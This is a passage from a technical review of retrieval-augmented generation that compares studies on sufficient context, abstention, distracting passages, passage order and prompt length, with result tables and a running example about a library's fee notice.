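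A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not fill gaps with assumptions. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. Contradictory or ambiguous passages are also insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. A strict judge might even reject the March notice on its own, since it doesn't name the library.

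Joren and colleagues had people label 115 questions, each paired with its passages, then tested whether a model could reproduce the labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93.0% of the labels when given instructions and one worked example, and with 87.0% without the example. Checking whether the reference answer appears in the passages gave 80.9% agreement, but that requires knowing the answer. With only 115 cases, the true accuracy of the best method could be from about 87% to 96%.

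They then used this automatic rater on three public test sets. It rated the context sufficient for 77% of questions in FreshQA, whose sources people had picked by hand, but for only about 45% in MuSiQue and 44% in HotpotQA. MuSiQue's questions are supposed to be answerable from the passages it supplies, so a test set's labels don't guarantee that a prompt contains enough information to answer the question.

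### Answers with and without sufficient context

The table shows, in percentages, how five models did on the 115 questions that people had labelled. The context was sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
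| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Correct answers without support also count as unsupported output, so its rate is the sum of the correct and wrong answer rates on the right-hand side. It ranges from 27% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between models are not meaningful.

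Models also made mistakes when the evidence was in the passages. Some failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. In other cases the passages contradicted the reference answer, so the answer marked wrong may have agreed with the passages.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two members of the same team, reports that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when it had no passages and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. This suggests that related passages make a model answer when it would otherwise abstain. In the study's breakdown, however, the first rate covers all the questions in a test set, while the second covers only those whose passages were insufficient, which are probably harder.

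Comparing the same questions with and without retrieval avoids that problem, but it doesn't separate desirable drops in abstention from undesirable ones. When passages were added, Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of this drop is desirable because many of the prompts now contained the answer.

### Correct answers without the evidence

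Without sufficient context, models did much better on the public test sets than on the 115 labelled questions. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient context, then without it.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
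| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues examined the unexpected successes. Some were lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions or which of two bands has more members. A guess on these has about a 50% chance of being right. Other successes came from guessing the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. In others, the passages supplied part of the answer and the rest came from the model's training. For example, the passages listed the actresses in a film, and the training data covered the role one of them had played in a television series. A few successes resulted from errors by the automatic rater or the grader.

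They believe that most of these answers came from training. Yet they report that many remained after they removed questions the model could answer without any passages. Both can be true if the model often recalls one missing fact from training rather than the whole answer.

No model has learned when Eastbrook Library changed its fees, so the library should expect a result closer to the 8% to 23% on the labelled questions, which the team chose because they depend on the context.

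### The recall at which retrieval starts to help

Questions whose retrieved passages lack the needed evidence may also be harder, so sorting questions by their passages doesn't show which factor caused the errors. In *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024) changed the passages and kept the questions the same. They started with every gold document in the prompt, then replaced gold documents with distractors to lower evidence recall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. At each level, they compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy without retrieval.

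The first three tests in the table are question answering, with 2,000 questions each. The others are programming tests, with 100 to 200 problems each. Their documents describe Python functions, and a program passes if it produces the right output. The last three columns give the lowest tested recall at which retrieval beat no retrieval.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, recall 0 | Recall 0.6 | Recall 1.0 | Threshold, Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
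|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 27.3% | 59.2% | 78.7% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| HotpotQA | 23.9% | 55.2% | 73.0% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA | 64.2% | 78.9% | 90.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CoNaLa (code) | 35.7% | 51.2% | 59.5% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| DS1000 (code) | 43.3% | 44.6% | 49.0% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PNE (code) | 76.0% | 79.6% | 83.8% | Never | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If accuracy rises in a straight line between the two ends, the threshold is

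R* = (c − b) / (a − b)

where a is accuracy with all the evidence, b is accuracy with distractors only and c is accuracy with no passages. A model that already knows the subject has a high c and needs better retrieval to gain anything. TriviaQA asks about famous facts, such as who won a particular Super Bowl, so its thresholds are close to 1.

The thresholds can also be used to estimate how much distractors lower accuracy. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 48.6% with retrieval at a recall of 0.4, no better than with no passages. It must therefore have scored at least 48.6% without passages, but it scored 27.3% when the prompt held only distractors. The related passages lowered its accuracy by more than 21 points.

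Retrieval helped much less with code than with question answering. Going from no gold documents to all of them raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 6 to 24 points on code and by 26 to 51 points on question answering. A model can copy a fact from a passage, but it still has to turn a description of a function into a working program. These models had also seen popular Python libraries in training. Zhao and colleagues expect larger gains for private libraries, which they did not test.

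Perfect recall also caused some failures. On between 2.4% and 6.9% of the questions, and up to 12.6% of the programming tasks, a model succeeded without retrieved documents but failed when given every gold document. For example, one system gave 1958 as the year the Indian institute IISc got its current name. The passage lists 1958 as the year IISc became a university, and it also contains the correct answer, 1909.

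Real prompts are messier than these. When Zhao and colleagues added five more distractors and shuffled the order, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.0% on TriviaQA at perfect recall. Its threshold of 1.0 implies that it scored at least 84.9% with no passages, so retrieval never improved its accuracy in this condition. Zhao and colleagues still treat their thresholds as a valid guide to noisy systems, which looks too optimistic for subjects a model knows well.

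For the library, c is close to zero and almost any recall would increase the number of correct answers. However, accuracy doesn't distinguish invented dates from abstentions.

### Splitting the unsupported rate

The overall rate of unsupported output is a weighted average of two rates:

U = R × u₁ + (1 − R) × u₀

Here R is the share of questions whose evidence reaches the prompt, u₁ is the unsupported rate for those questions, and u₀ is the unsupported rate for the rest. If each question has a single gold passage, R is the average evidence recall.

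If the rates were, hypothetically, 5% with the evidence and 40% without it, an evidence recall of 0.8 would give a total of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Raising recall to 0.9 would lower the total to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, and even perfect ranking would leave 5%. A designer could also keep recall at 0.8 and improve the generator. Halving u₀, the rate without the evidence, to 20% would lower the total to 8%, slightly below the 8.5% reached by raising recall to 0.9.

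Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures follow the same kind of average. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, averaging the scores at recall 0 and 1 in this way predicts 68.4% at a recall of 0.8, and the measured score was 69.6%.

However, gold labels can give a misleading value for R. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) ran four retrieval methods on 858 conversational questions and selected the prompts with no gold document. A language model judged that 28% of these prompts still contained the answer when the weakest method was used, and 72% when the strongest was used. The answer was often in a document that the test's makers had mined as a hard negative. The same labelling error can spoil the training of embedding models.

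With the strongest method, 18.4% of prompts lacked a gold document but only 4.9% lacked the answer. At the hypothetical rates of 5% and 40%, the formula would give an unsupported rate of 11.4% using the first figure and 6.7% using the second. The exact figures depend on the judge, but with all seven judges, a missing gold document became a less reliable sign of a missing answer as retrieval improved. A designer using the formula should therefore judge whether each prompt is sufficient instead of counting gold passages.

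### Tests of newer models

The largest recent test is by Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*. They built a store from the Minecraft Wiki as of 31 March 2025, then wrote 300 questions about things added to the game later and 700 that can be answered from the store. They tested 27 models, some both with and without a reasoning mode, for a total of 40 set-ups.

One test question is how many armour points copper horse armour gives a horse. The passages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper, which was added later. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is not a recognised item and gives 0 points. The correct figure is 4. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no basis for saying that the item doesn't exist. In the library example,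 the equivalent would be answering "Eastbrook Library still charges late fees", which a visitor could easily believe.

| Set-up | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval made models abstain more in the newer study, whereas they abstained less in the 2024 study. The newer comparison isolates the effect of missing information better because it counts only questions that the store cannot answer. But the missing information may be unusually easy to notice, since a list of four kinds of armour makes it obvious that the fifth is missing.

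On unanswerable questions, adding a reranker and a query-rewriting step lowered the rate of correct abstention for all 12 models that Thakur and colleagues tested. Sending ten passages instead of five also lowered the average rate. A likely reason is that a pipeline that is good at finding the gold passage also finds more convincing substitutes when there isn't one. If so, changes that raise R can also raise u₀, and the formula's forecast of 8.5% would be too low.

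Larger models answered more accurately but did not abstain more reliably. Newer models did not abstain more reliably either, but this finding changes if premise denials count as abstentions, because some recent families, such as Qwen3.5, often deny the premise.

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 openly available models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Each model received 300 prompts with sufficient evidence and 300 without. The table shows four of the 12 models.

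| Model | Answered without sufficient evidence | Refused with sufficient evidence | Median time for a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% | 588 ms |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% | 331 ms |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% | 855 ms |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% | 358 ms |

Even the most cautious of the 12 models answered two in five of the prompts it should have declined, and it refused almost one in five of those it should have answered. Instructing models of this size to abstain is not enough to make them do so reliably.

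There is less evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) covers eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised these two models' abstention rates by 10.8 and 11.1 percentage points. The other six models' rates rose by less, and none of those increases was statistically significant. Astra already abstained on 63.0% of questions when the correct answer was present, which suggests that a high abstention rate can reflect general caution more than recognition that something is missing. The test removes an answer rather than a passage, so it is only indirect evidence about RAG.

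Models can also abstain too readily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 scored notably well at abstaining, but the Claude family also showed the strongest tendency to abstain when the evidence was sufficient. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) traced the failures of one commercial product in pilot runs. In a third of these failures, the product abstained although the answer was in the retrieved text, so better ranking would not have prevented them.

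Since 2024, models have become much better at answering from passages, but these tests do not show a comparable improvement in abstaining. The studies use different questions and scoring, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

### Checking the passages before answering

The simplest remedy is to check whether the retrieved context is sufficient and abstain when it isn't. In slides on their study *Sufficient Context*, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) object that this throws away many correct answers. On the public test sets, a third to three-fifths of the replies that the larger models gave without sufficient context were correct, and abstaining would have discarded them. This loss matters for a general assistant, but much less for a service that promises to answer only from its documents, because the documents didn't support those answers.

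Joren and colleagues' alternative, selective generation, combines two signals. One is the sufficiency label, and the other is the model's own estimate that its answer is right. A logistic regression turns them into a predicted risk of a wrong answer, and the system abstains if the risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Two measures describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

selective accuracy = correct answers / questions answered

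Suppose a system answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it instead abstains on 30 questions, 10 of which it would have answered correctly, its coverage falls to 70% and its selective accuracy rises to 50/70, or 71%, but users lose those 10 correct answers.

Adding the sufficiency label to the confidence estimate raised selective accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points at the same coverage. The largest gains were for Gemma on HotpotQA. The label made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, probably because the model got most of those questions wrong even with sufficient context.

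The method is slow. For open models, estimating confidence took 20 sampled answers and five more calls to judge them. The label came from a 24-billion-parameter rater, which would need about 2.3 seconds to process 6,000 tokens on an A100, according to the compute formula for rerankers.

Chen and colleagues built a much faster check called RINSE. It adds three scores that measure whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. Given a sufficient and an insufficient example from the same source, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model on the same task and 50% for chance.

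RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds on one graphics processor. If it ran within the 65 milliseconds the library has for reranking, the reranker could score about 12 candidates instead of 30, and more gold passages would be lost. Running the check while the generator processes the prompt would avoid the delay, but the check would no longer save the generator any work. The score of 83.7% also comes from comparing matched pairs. A live system needs one cut-off for all questions, and the pairwise score doesn't measure how many good answers that cut-off would block.

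Training the generator to abstain has given mixed results. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, after changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. Abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which abstained too often. Its training raised correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the questions the store could answer.

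### Searching again

A system can also respond to a missing passage by searching again. This is the only remedy that can produce a supported answer, and models working as agents can repeat it many times. In *RAGMark*'s set-up, each extra round would add at least 0.2 seconds for searching, reranking and processing the new prompt.

In *DeclineCraft*, the generator could ask for up to two more searches if it judged the passages insufficient. Across the test's 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, the option to search again produced the equivalent of about six more correct answers and 30 fewer correct abstentions. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained after the first search on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

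The accuracy gain was small partly because the first search had already put the target passage in the prompt for 91% of the answerable questions. A system with a weaker first search could gain more, but the extra searches would still bring in related passages for questions that the store cannot answer. If an unsupported answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the results of this test suggest that the extra searches would be worthwhile only where fewer than about 7% of questions have no answer in the store.

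## Controlled experiments with misleading, reordered and surplus passages

Even when the gold passage reaches the prompt, the generator may take its answer from another passage. Placing one strongly misleading passage beside the gold one lowered the accuracy of seven 2024 models by 6 to 11 percentage points. Passage order mattered much less when a real search had chosen the passages. Adding passages helped up to about 10 or 20, but citations began to worsen well before that. The well-known claim that random passages improve answers has mostly not held for newer models.

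### The distracting effect

The library's fee notice and its opening hours both lack the answer, but the fee notice is more likely to draw a wrong one. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turn this difference into a number. They give a generator the question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to answer from the passage or reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the generator fails to abstain:

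DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the library's generator abstained with probability 0.15 on the fee notice and 0.95 on the opening hours, the two passages' distracting effects would be 0.85 and 0.05. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if its score is above 0.8 and a weak one if its score is below 0.2. Calculating the score takes little compute because the generator only has to process the prompt, not write an answer.

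A generator that can answer a question from memory may do so despite the instruction, which raises the score of every passage for that question. Amiraz and colleagues therefore treat the score as a way to compare passages for the same question. But their fixed limits of 0.8 and 0.2 apply across questions, so some "hard" distractors may score high only because their questions are easy.

They looked for distractors in three ways:

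- An ordinary search, with or without a reranker, from which they took the highest-ranked passage that neither contained nor implied the answer.
- A search with an altered question vector, q − λa, where a is the embedding of the correct answer and λ sets how much of it to subtract. This favours passages that are close to the question but far from the answer.
- A language model that wrote passages of four kinds: a fact on a related topic, a hypothetical case with a different answer, a denial of a wrong answer, and a wrong answer presented as uncertain.

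Ordinary search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but other methods supplied it for about 48% of questions. Among the written passages, uncertain claims were the most distracting and related facts the least.

One test question asked which film has the song "On the Road Again". The gold passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a written distractor describes the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a misconception. With both passages in the prompt, the small model Falcon 3 3B still answered "Smokey and the Bandit II". The distractor's score was 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Across all the passages, some models were easier to distract than others, but largely the same passages were more distracting for each model.

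The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions for five of the seven models, and how many percentage points they lost when a distractor appeared with the gold passage. Each loss is the average over both orders of the two passages.

| Generator | Correct with gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
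| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter model lost 5.9 points, barely less than the 8-billion one did, so the larger size helped little. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. A reply that named both films would therefore have passed, and the true losses may be somewhat larger.

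Training on hard distractors mostly improved accuracy on prompts without a relevant passage. After Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on 800 questions, its accuracy on such prompts from Natural Questions rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. The extra correct answers came mainly from the model's memory, not the passages, so this gain would not carry over to a private store whose contents the model hasn't memorized. On prompts with a relevant passage, accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 59.8%, compared with 63.2% after training on ordinary reranked results.

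### Why a better ranker brings in worse distractors

Among the top five results, adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection, since a better ranker makes fewer errors but the ones that remain are harder to detect. For example, a reranker easily removes the library's parking notice but may keep the fee notice, which has the right library, the right subject and the word "stops". The features that mislead the reranker are also likely to mislead the generator.

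Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found the same pattern with BM25 and an embedding model, each with and without a reranker, as the stronger combinations retrieved more relevant passages and more distracting ones. With embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten. In their conclusion, they write that these passages "degrade answer accuracy", which goes beyond what they measured. The score measures whether a generator would answer from the passage alone, not whether the passage changed its answer when nine others were present.

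Better ranking still improved answers overall. With five passages in rank order, adding the reranker raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 51.2% to 59.3% after BM25, and from 68.0% to 68.5% after embedding search. The benefit comes from questions whose evidence is in the store. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, a reranker and query rewriting made answers worse on questions that the store couldn't answer.

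### The order of the passages

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made passage order a common concern by describing language models that used information at the start or end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Experiments of this kind usually place one relevant passage at different positions in a list of irrelevant ones.

Passage order could have a large effect on accuracy in older models. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 one gold passage and 18 distractors, with the question at the end of the prompt. Accuracy was 37.9% with the gold passage next to the question, 23.6% with it at the far end and 18.0% with it in the middle.

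Cuconasu and colleagues found a smaller effect when they moved a relevant passage through a list of five given to Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested this first with weak distractors and then with a hard distractor in a fixed place. The fifth passage was next to the question. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Other passages | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
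| Weak distractors only | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard distractor 3rd | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Hard distractor 5th | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by at most 4.3 points, while adding a hard distractor lowered it by five to eight. The distractor also lowered accuracy more when it was next to the question than when it was in the middle. A good position therefore increases a passage's influence whether or not the passage is useful.

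To test whether reordering helps in practice, Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages from embedding search and reranking in five ways. Two arrangements used the results of the controlled experiments. One put the highest-ranked passages in the positions where relevant passages had worked best, and the other put them where distractors had done the least harm.

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
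|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 68.5 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Best last, next to the question | 71.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Best where relevant passages work best | 71.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Best where distractors do least harm | 70.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

No arrangement differed significantly from a random order. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to relevant passages and hard distractors both ranking near the top, so that a favoured position helps either one. The effect of position may also simply be small. It was at most five points in the controlled tests, where each prompt had exactly one relevant passage, and it may be smaller in real top-five lists, which often have several or none.

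Placing the best passage last beat placing it first in all seven combinations of generator and search method, by 0.1 to 2.8 points. The seven comparisons share the same questions, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent comparisons would be. Still, reversing the list takes no time, so it is worth trying when the prompt ends with the question.

### How many passages to include

Leto and colleagues, whose tests of approximate search were described earlier, also varied the number of passages. The table gives their results for Mistral 7B on ASQA. Correctness is the percentage of reference answers that appear in the output. Citation precision is the percentage of citations that are needed to support their statements, so it falls when the generator adds superfluous ones.

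| Passages | Evidence recall | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.16 | 33.7 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 38.7 | 58.5 | 53.9 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 38.1 | 53.8 | 47.4 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 32.8 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Gold passages only | 1.00 | 50.7 | 65.2 | 62.3 |

Increasing the number of passages from 10 to 100 nearly doubled the share of the evidence retrieved, but the generator gave fewer correct answers. Correct answers peaked at 10 passages, though the margins of error for 5, 10 and 20 overlap. The fall at 100 is clear. Citation precision was highest with two passages and citation recall with five, so a designer who cares about supported answers should use fewer passages than one who cares only about correct answers.

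The decline at 100 passages depends on the task. On Natural Questions, Mistral's correctness was 56.8% with 10 passages, 61.1% with 20 and 60.3% with 100. Using too few passages lowered correctness more. With only the top passage, correctness was 37.9%, below the 46.7% with no passages, and retrieval didn't help until the prompt had four passages.

Adding passages can make answers more accurate but their citations worse. When Leto and colleagues used ColBERT to find passages for Llama 2, increasing the number of passages from two to ten raised correctness on Natural Questions from 53.5% to 59.2% but lowered citation recall from 57.5% to 21.0%. A test that scored only the answers would have favoured ten passages, even though a user who checked the citations would find most of them useless. The low recall doesn't prove that four-fifths of the statements lacked support, because recall also drops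 when the model cites the wrong passage or omits a citation.

A simple model suggests why surplus passages do harm. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, treat the passages as competitors for the generator's attention. If the score of the decisive evidence has an upper limit and there are N independent distractors, then

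accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) × qᴺ

Here q is the chance that a given distractor scores below the threshold at which it would draw too much attention from the evidence, and a₀ is the accuracy when at least one distractor reaches that threshold. With q = 0.99 and a₀ = 0.3, the limit is 97% for 5 distractors and 56% for 100. To keep accuracy constant, the evidence's lead over a typical distractor has to grow roughly with √(2 log N).

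The formula assumes that all distractors are equally strong, which isn't true of a ranked list. Cuconasu and colleagues found that passages far down the ranking had almost no distracting effect. The 20th passage is therefore less distracting than the 5th, which may be why correctness hardly changed between 10 and 20 passages.

### Do random passages help?

*The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that unrelated text can improve answers. When a prompt held four retrieved passages, filling the remaining space with random ones raised accuracy by up to 0.07, a relative gain of 35%. Accuracy also rose when the added text came from Reddit or consisted of nonsense sentences.

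Leto and colleagues couldn't reproduce the benefit. They started with five gold passages from ASQA, on which Mistral scored 50.7% for correctness, and added five others at various levels of similarity to the question. Correctness fell to between 39.7% and 43.5%, and citation recall fell too. In a second test, correctness was 49.9% after adding close neighbours of the question and 49.2% after adding passages ranked around 95th to 100th. They also found no sign that more similar passages do more harm, although both differences are within the margin of error.

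The two studies put the extra text in different places. In *The Power of Noise*, random passages helped when they came first and the gold passage was next to the question. Leto and colleagues put the extra passages after the gold ones, and so between the evidence and the question. Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the original experiment with Llama 2 and got these percentages of correct answers:

| Random passages added | Gold passage next to the question | Gold passage farthest from the question |
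|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 48.8 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 52.0 | 30.8 |
| 14 | 58.7 | 35.5 |

The loss that Leto and colleagues found with Mistral agrees with the last column, so it doesn't refute the original result. They also tested Llama 2, where correctness fell from 47.4% to 43.1% or less. That test could have settled the matter, but they describe the extra passages as coming first in the prompt in their text and last in the caption of the results table. They also used several gold passages per question and asked for long answers with citations, whereas the original study used one gold passage and limited answers to 15 tokens.

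Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the original settings, and these changes mattered more than the random text. The original prompt required an answer of at most five tokens, and required "NO-RES" if the documents didn't contain an answer. It also left out the formatting meant for chat models. The revised version used that formatting, allowed 100 tokens and dropped both requirements. All these prompts had the gold passage next to the question.

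| Model | Original settings, gold only | With 14 random passages | Revised settings, gold only | With 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

Llama 3's large gain under the original settings was an artefact. With only the gold passage, 73.6% of its outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores, and adding random passages made this failure less common. Unwarranted refusals explain part of Llama 2's gain. With the new formatting and the longer limit but the old instruction, adding random passages still raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 68.9%, and about half of its errors with the gold passage alone contained the refusal "NO-RES". Under the fully revised settings, adding 14 random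 passages slightly lowered every model's score.

Part of the dispute remains unresolved. Qwen 2.5 gained about two points from random passages when the instruction was worded differently. Mazuryk and colleagues tested the newer models only with the gold passage present, so they didn't check whether random text still helps alongside ordinary search results. They did reproduce the gain from combining random text with search results for Llama 2 under the original settings, from 18.7% to 26.1% with four retrieved passages and 15 random ones.

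Designers have little reason to add random text to prompts. The clearest gains came from settings that suppressed answers the models could have given, and longer prompts take longer to process. If random text makes a model less likely to refuse, it could also increase unsupported answers when the evidence is missing, but none of these studies measured that effect.

### Tests of newer models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them notice that a passage is irrelevant. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven of these models on 11 datasets, three of which involve RAG. They added a random document, an unrelated chat history or a hard distractor that a language model had written for the question. Each cell in the table gives the score without a distractor, then the score with a hard one.

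| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on two of the datasets and almost nothing on the third. Random documents lowered its score by at most three points on all three. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more reasoning the models wrote and the less accurate they became, so the additional reasoning did not prevent the loss of accuracy.

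The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". The 80% drop is for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of a larger one. It is measured in the harmonic mean of all 11 scores, which a single very low score can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 on a customer-service test unrelated to RAG. With an ordinary average, its drop would be 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 29% instead of the reported 38%.

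Telling the models how to use the context rarely helped. Training that rewarded a model for picking out the useful information worked better, raising Qwen3-4B's overall score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 33.4. However, the model's scores on the three RAG datasets rose by only three to four points.

Real documents did much less damage. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) took 270 questions about long documents and added two or four other documents of 10 to 40 pages each. Some were on the same subject as the source, and others were of similar length but on random subjects, which separates the effect of a misleading topic from that of a longer prompt. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

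| Model | Source document only | With four random documents | With four similar documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Similar documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy more than random ones did, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the tests with two and four documents. The pattern was weaker for grok-4.3 and absent for gemini-3.5-flash with four documents. The drop of 5.6 points for gpt-5-mini amounts to 15 questions in a single run.

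Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the kind of distractor each used. Luo and colleagues searched for documents on the same topic and removed any that seemed to contain the answer, but such documents don't necessarily offer a plausible wrong answer. Lee and colleagues had a model write a distractor for each question. A fee notice with a wrong date would be closer to Lee and colleagues' test, and a long report on library funding would be closer to *MUDDLE*.

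Ghaffari and colleagues tested distractors that do contain a wrong answer. They hid one fact in ordinary prose from a novel, along with several decoys that stated different values in the same phrasing, and asked GPT-4o for the fact. The model was right in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight out of ten with each of 300, 500 and 1,000. In all six errors, it gave a decoy's value.

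They present this as a decline with length, but the evidence is weak. If length made no difference, there would still be about a 15% chance that all six errors fell outside the shortest condition. Accuracy also stayed at 80% from 300 to 1,000 sentences, whereas steadily increasing competition should have lowered it further.

The second experiment kept the length at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens, and changed only the distractors. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the distractors were unrelated records, but only 88.9% when they followed the same template as the correct record and described other entities. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.7%, which was not a significant change. Distractors whose entities shared a surname with the correct one did little to lower either model's accuracy. This suggests that in a store of near-identical notices, a common layout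 may cause more errors than similar names.

Hard distractors therefore still mislead some capable models, though the loss ranges from zero to 50 points. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Wrong answers that the prompt supports

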